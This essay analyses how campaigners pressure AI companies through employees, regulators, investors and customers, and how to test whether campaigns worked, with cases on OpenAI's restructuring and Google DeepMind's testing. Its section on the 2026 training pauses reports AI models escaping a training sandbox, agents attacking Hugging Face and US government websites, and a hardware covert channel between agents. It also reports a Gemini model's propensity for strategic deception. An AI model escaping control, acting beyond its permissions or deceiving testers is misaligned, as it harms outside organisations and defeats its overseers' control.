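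Altman apologised the next day and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Executives answered questions at a staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, six days after the Vox report, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. It also removed the ban from its standard paperwork. NBC Los Angeles reports one exception, for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. That may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says OpenAI released "a majority" of former staff rather than all.

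Refusing to make this concession would have been riskier for OpenAI than making it. If OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, it was giving up a threat it had not carried out, though its former staff could now criticise it. The company was already facing public criticism. Both leaders of its team on long-term risks had just resigned, one of them complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and the actress Scarlett Johansson was accusing the company of imitating her voice. Former employees could also check that OpenAI had conceded, because each received the message.

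The "Right to Warn" letter came out on 4 June, 12 days after OpenAI's reversal, so it cannot have caused it. In the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct when many of the risks from AI are still legal. They asked every advanced AI company to make four promises:

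1. It will not ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

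Thirteen people signed, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, which suggests they still feared for their jobs.

OpenAI had already met much of the first demand for its own staff. Progress on reporting channels took longer and involved other campaigners. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group, asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. OpenAI published its policy, and AIWI and a group of experts then reviewed it and sent the company their findings. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded the policy and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

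Of the six developers on the scoreboard in AIWI's *AI Companies*, only OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, and none publishes what happens to the concerns staff raise. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's policy for sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Governments have since provided some of the protection that companies did not. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list whistleblower protections among the rules that now bind frontier developers in California and the EU.

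Employees can threaten to leave, and they know things that outsiders do not. They are well suited to pressing demands about their own rights or a particular contract, because they can often see whether the company complies. But many own shares, so a concession that lowers the company's value also costs them money. They also have little power over rival companies. This may be why the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", about 1,200 by the time Nolan reported on it, addressed Washington instead of their employers.

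### Regulators and legislators

Regulators have the most leverage when a company needs their permission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which from 2019 controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 the company proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

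The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, and either could have sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Delay would have been expensive, because OpenAI reportedly stood to lose part of a $40 billion funding round if it did not finish by the end of 2025.

Two groups of campaigners appealed to the attorneys general in April 2025 with different demands. On 9 April a coalition of about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, filed a petition with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) describes this as a formal step that would oblige him to respond. The coalition wanted him to halt the conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and ordered OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits, according to San Francisco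 Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

The other group wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as controlling a leading AI company would. It asked both attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

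On 5 May, 26 days after the petition, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. In the same announcement, OpenAI dropped the caps on investors' profits and did not explain what "control" would mean.

The campaigners responded with more exact demands. In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a controlling shareholder can normally elect directors but cannot run the company, and that those directors would still have to balance the mission against profit. It asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write the mission's priority into the new corporation's founding document. It also asked that the nonprofit have the power to fire directors and executives, or another way to enforce that priority.

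The attorneys general agreed in October not to object, in return for commitments. The table compares what the two groups of campaigners asked for with the final arrangement, including the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.

| What campaigners wanted | Final arrangement |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps full control | It alone appoints the corporation's directors, it can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release |
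| The mission comes before profit in every decision | It comes first in decisions about safety and security |
| Most directors are independent | Yes, but the corporation's board judges who is independent |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI | The corporation adopts the charter that contains the promise, but the promise is not in its founding document |
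| The nonprofit governs any AGI that OpenAI builds | No separate right to do so |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | No cap, but the nonprofit gets 26% of the shares and may get more if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
| Independent nonprofits receive the full value of the charity's assets | Not included |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission. The terms are easier to enforce than most promises campaigners win. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a weakening of the nonprofit's rights. Its executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes.

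The nonprofit may still not use its powers. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. OpenAI has not published the document that sets out some of the safety committee's powers. The nonprofit could also receive extra shares, which gives it a reason to favour fast growth when caution might serve the public better. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did fire Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

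The campaigners cannot take all the credit for these terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the petition, and Bonta was also investigating by then. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that the two attorneys general prompted the May reversal. OpenAI also had its own reason to leave the nonprofit with special voting powers, which could help block a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. The final terms do resemble the second letter's requests for a duty to the mission and a power to remove directors, but Jennings says that she had focused on the mission and the nonprofit's control from the start.

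The coalition that had wanted the assets moved kept campaigning. In May 2026, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) called on Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It also called on him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, even though Jennings had hired a financial adviser to analyse the transaction.

The restructuring took about ten months from proposal to final terms. Campaigners could use the same approach when a company needs approval for a merger or a stock market listing, but a regulator can impose only what its legal powers allow. Jennings and Bonta could protect a charity's mission, but they would have had no similar power over a developer that had never been a charity.

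Legislators can create new powers, though this usually takes much longer. Until then, they can offer mostly publicity, as the parliamentarians did when they signed PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind. Legislators are the best target for a demand such as a pause, because a law can also bind a company's rivals.

### Investors

Investors can refuse to provide more money, sell their shares or vote against management. At a listed company, shareholders can also propose resolutions, such as one asking for a report on the risks of the company's AI. Shareholders usually vote on these once a year, and in the US the results are generally not binding.

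Founders can make such votes almost impossible to win. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta both have a class of shares with ten votes each. If founders hold all of these shares and everyone else's carry one vote each, the founders need just over 9% of all shares for a majority of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. So a low overall result can include substantial support from other shareholders. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a resolution and it gets 10% overall, a quarter of the other votes were in favour. Microsoft and Amazon have no founder with a majority, so campaigners have a better chance of winning there.

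At a private company, campaigners cannot buy a few shares and propose a resolution. They have to persuade the funds and large companies that already own it, and those investors may want the opposite. The April letter on OpenAI's restructuring cites reports that some recent investors had invested on condition that the company remove its cap on profits.

A stock market listing would give campaigners more access to OpenAI's shareholders but little more power over the company. Under the October 2025 terms, shareholders can remove a director only with two-thirds of the vote, and the nonprofit held 26% of the shares. If the nonprofit opposed the removal and all shareholders voted, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would then appoint the replacement.

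Pressure from investors is better suited to demands for disclosure, because hidden risks can cost them money. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describe their coalition's letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks in its unusual structure before it lists its shares. They also warn investors that OpenAI's nonprofit must put its mission ahead of the share price. The warning could backfire, since investors who learn that the nonprofit can halt a profitable release may press OpenAI to weaken the nonprofit's powers.

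### Choosing between the routes

| Intermediary | What it can withhold | Likely speed | Suitable demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Subscriptions and goodwill | Days | Reversing one visible decision |
| Business customers | Contracts | Months, often at renewal | Test reports and other contract terms |
| Employees | Work, and silence about what they know | Days to months | Staff rights, particular projects |
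| Investors | Money and votes | The next funding round or annual meeting | Disclosure of risks |
| Regulators | Permission | Months | Terms that existing law can enforce |
| Legislators | Freedom from new rules | Often years | Costly changes that rivals must also make |

Success on one route can help campaigners on another. When OpenAI released most of its former staff from their exit agreements in 2024, it gave up little money but made it safer for them to criticise the company. Eleven months later, nine former employees signed the letter asking two attorneys general to stop its restructuring. Some might have signed anyway, but under the old agreements they could have been risking equity worth millions.

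## How to tell whether a campaign worked

Campaigners can get five kinds of result, whichever group they work through, and people often mistake one for another. The table applies these categories to PauseAI UK's August 2025 letter to Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Result | What would show it | What followed the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Press coverage, signatures, turnout | National coverage, and 63 parliamentary signatures by the latest count |
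| A reply | A statement or a meeting | Google said it was fulfilling its commitments |
| A promise | A commitment about future conduct | None in Google's statements to the press |
| Changed conduct | Something the company does differently | Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its next major model |
| Reduced risk | A lower chance of serious harm | Unknown |

Each result is weak evidence of the next, because the company can stop at any point. A spokesperson can write a reply in an hour, and a promise requires little action until it falls due. Suppose 60% of the campaigns that attract attention get a reply, and 30% of those get a promise. Companies keep half of the promises, and 40% of the kept promises reduce risk. On these invented figures, 3.6% of the campaigns that attract attention would reduce risk this way. A company can also skip a step, as Google did if the letter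 led it to change its conduct without promising anything.

The last step is the hardest to establish. The British institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Finding a gap makes people safer only if the company closes it or holds the model back.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that the next model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google released it because its experts thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, since the model was not good enough at acting covertly. They may have been right. But Google also wrote that the outside tests had confirmed its current approach, so the tests may not have changed anything.

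### Early access to Gemini 3 Pro

Google had admitted to TIME that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. PauseAI UK has noted that the institute got Gemini 3 Pro before release, a couple of months after the letter. Google confirmed the early access in its launch announcement of 18 November 2025, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, writing that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". It did not say when the institute received the model, so the access could have begun before the letter.

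Early access was not among PauseAI UK's three requests, although the letter quoted Google's promise to test models before deploying them. There are also at least six other explanations for what Google did:

1. *Google returned to its usual practice.* Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, it was one of four companies that promised the institute early access, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The institute later tested Gemini Ultra before its release, as three people told TIME for *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).
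2. *Competitors were doing it.* The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in 2024.
3. *Journalists had already complained.* Fortune (2025) accused Google of going back on its commitments in April, more than four months before the letter.
4. *Google wanted a wider deal with the British government.* On 10 December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership covering public services and security research. The memorandum published by the UK government also gives British scientists priority access to some of the company's models. The two sides were presumably negotiating while Google prepared the launch.
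5. *Google was already improving its reports.* Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out on the day of that model's release, four weeks before the letter, and included interim results from outside testers.
6. *The law was changing.* The EU's AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models and to notify regulators of the riskiest ones, according to TNW (2026). This could help to explain better reports, but it does not require a company to give a British institute early access.

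The campaign could have worked through some of these. For example, sixty parliamentarians' signatures might have made British officials more insistent in their negotiations with Google. The Deep Think card appeared a month after PauseAI's protest outside Google's offices, so the protest could have prompted it, although the letter could not have.

Bayes' rule shows how much the sequence of events should change someone's mind. Let H be the hypothesis that the campaign influenced Google's decisions about testing, and let E be the fact that the institute got Gemini 3 Pro early. Then

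P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The following probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% belief that the campaign influenced Google. She thinks early access was 90% likely if it did and 70% likely if it did not, because Google had given such access before. Her new belief should be

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

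She should therefore become only slightly more confident. If Google had rarely given early access before, the same event would have been much stronger evidence.

| Belief before | Belief after, if access was 70% likely without the campaign's influence | Belief after, if it was 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 33% |
| 20% | 24% | 53% |
| 40% | 46% | 75% |

A campaign can also influence a decision without changing its outcome. If the campaign raised the chance of early access from 70% to 90%, Google would probably have given access anyway. Assuming the campaign never made access less likely, the chance that it changed the outcome is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.74, or about 5%.

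The observer should also count what Google did not do as evidence. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro refers to "third party evaluator(s)" without naming them or dating their tests. Suppose she thinks this omission was 60% likely if the campaign had influenced Google and 95% likely if it had not. Her estimate of the probability that the campaign influenced Google then falls from 24% to 17%, below where she started. If campaigners told her only about the early access, she would be too confident.

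### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, in the same months as marches demanding a pause. The dates alone make the marches look very effective.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Hundreds march past the developers' San Francisco offices |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| 18 August | TIME reports that OpenAI has paused frontier training |
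| 17 September | Marchers return to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model gets onto the internet during training |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents misbehaved on US government websites, and announces a pause hours later |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes frontier training |
| 20 October | "Freeze AI Now" rallies take place across the US |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it trains its frontier models without internet access |

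The reported reasons for OpenAI's training pauses were about security. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributed the first pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated that pause to July, after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack.

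ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement explaining the second pause. On 20 September a model exploited a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped frontier training and set teams of AI agents to search for other weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and a way for agents to communicate through a computer's hardware. OpenAI resumed training after strengthening its defences.

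Anthropic has disclosed that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. The White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement. OpenAI therefore also had a competitor's example and a government instruction to consider.

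The companies' explanation fits the details better than pressure from the marches does. OpenAI restarted after 11 days, when it had repaired its systems, although no rival had agreed to stop and no government had signed a treaty. The October rallies also can't have caused the move to offline training. The model that escaped on 20 September escaped from the offline environment, so OpenAI had built that environment at least a month before the rallies.

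Even when a company does almost exactly what people asked, the request may not be the reason. In September an OpenAI security engineer wrote that nearly all of their posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models from the internet. OpenAI then announced roughly that measure. But the engineer had cited them as evidence of how little the public understood about training, which suggests that the comments didn't prompt the decision.

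A company's stated reasons are not conclusive either. OpenAI would probably rather credit its own caution than credit protesters. Condon notes that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. That pressure might have persuaded OpenAI to stop training rather than quietly fix the problem. Testing this would require comparing its response with how it handled similar escapes under less scrutiny.

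### Better tests

Campaigners can make their claims of success more credible by publishing their demands, and what would count as meeting them, before they start. Otherwise they can look back over a year of company announcements and pick whichever looks most like a victory. The three requests in the letter to Google DeepMind are clear enough to check, and the result for Gemini 3 Pro is mixed.

| Request | What Google published for Gemini 3 Pro |
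|---|---|
| Count a model as deployed once the public can use it | A safety report on a model it called a "preview", but no such definition in the report |
| Set a timetable for reports on all future models | A report in the month of release, but no timetable in it |
| Name the outside testers and date their tests | Four names in the launch post, but no dates |

Keeping a record of this kind takes almost no effort, even if there is only one target. The record would be more useful if it included a forecast of how likely the company was to do each thing without the campaign. People outside the group should make that forecast, because campaigners have a reason to underestimate the likelihood.

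Researchers can also compare the target with companies that the campaign left alone. If they all improved by the same amount, the campaign probably made little difference. OpenAI released a research tool in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By August both companies had published a report on the day they released a new model, OpenAI for GPT-5 and Google for Deep Think. On this measure Google improved no more than OpenAI, although xAI still had no report for Grok 4.

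How campaigners chose the target affects the comparison. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had focused on Google because of its proximity (Google DeepMind is based in London). That makes the comparison fairer than if PauseAI had picked the company most likely to give in. But OpenAI was under pressure too, because two watchdogs had released a long report on its conduct that June. A campaign against one company may also frighten its competitors into improving, which would shrink the difference between them and make a successful campaign look ineffective.

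Better data cannot solve the problem of having so few companies to compare. Suppose there are five leading developers and campaigners target one at random. Even if the campaign has no effect, the target has a one in five chance of improving the most. Researchers often want the chance of such a coincidence to be below one in 20, which would take more than 20 companies. They can partly make up for this by following several releases from each company or by combining campaigns against different targets.

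Comparisons also need information that governments may keep secret. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the British institute the same early access as Google. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute publishes some of its work, such as its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but a list of published tests may leave out companies that cooperated privately.

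Internal documents and staff testimony can reveal much more about a single decision. One example would be an email in which a Google manager wrote that the company must give the institute Gemini 3 Pro early because of the parliamentarians' letter. The chance of such an email existing and coming to light might be 30% if the campaign influenced Google and 2% if it did not. Finding it would raise the observer's belief that the campaign influenced Google from 20% to 79%. Failing to find it would lower her belief only to about 15%, since companies rarely publish their emails.

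To find out why a company changed its testing, researchers would need a lawsuit that forced it to hand over documents, or former employees who were willing to talk. There are so few developers that only a handful of people may have made the decision, and the company could easily guess who had spoken. Interviewers should ask why the testing changed before they mention any campaign, so that they don't suggest the answer. Officials who dealt with the company can also help. For example, the office of Delaware's attorney general explained what had prompted OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control.

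Finally, somebody should check again a year later, because a company can behave well for one release while journalists are watching. For the letter to Google DeepMind, that would mean checking every model released by August 2026. By early September Google had released three versions of its smaller Flash model in six weeks, according to TNW, so the checker would have to decide in advance which releases were important enough to count. The group would also need to set aside money for this, since donors may be less interested in a campaign that ended a year ago.

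### Harms and costs

A campaign can change a company's conduct and still do more harm than good. The company may comply superficially, for instance by giving outside testers a model the day before release. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro used an earlier version, though Google found no material difference between its capabilities and those of the final version. To judge whether early access is useful, campaigners need to know how long the testers had, which version they used and whether they could test it without its safeguards.

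A company may also disclose less if campaigners use its disclosures against it. Researchers could look for this by scoring every company's documents on the same questions each year. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores Google this way on many points, and gives it 0 on disclosing the main sources of users' data in its training. If the target's scores fell but its competitors' did not, that would be a warning sign. The scores would not show whether executives had become less frank in private.

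Campaigns could also cause other people to lose access, because a company that fears its dealings with outside testers will end up in a hostile letter may stop dealing with them. Google doesn't appear to have done so. In December 2025, it agreed to share more models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The letter didn't necessarily lead to this agreement, or to the early access, but the agreement is evidence that the campaign didn't make Google withdraw from outside testing.

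The downside of a campaign that is easiest to overlook is that campaigners could have done something else instead. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, who later became Britain's technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. PauseAI UK could have spent all its effort on reviving those plans.

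Suppose a company campaign has a 5% chance of getting one model tested early that would otherwise have gone untested. Its expected gain is 0.05 of a tested model. If the same work spent on lobbying would raise the chance of a testing law by one percentage point, and the law would cover 20 such models, the expected gain would be 0.2 of a model, four times as much. The campaign would be the better choice only if lobbying raised the chance of a law by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But the two kinds of work can overlap, since some of the parliamentarians who signed PauseAI UK's letter may later vote on such a law.
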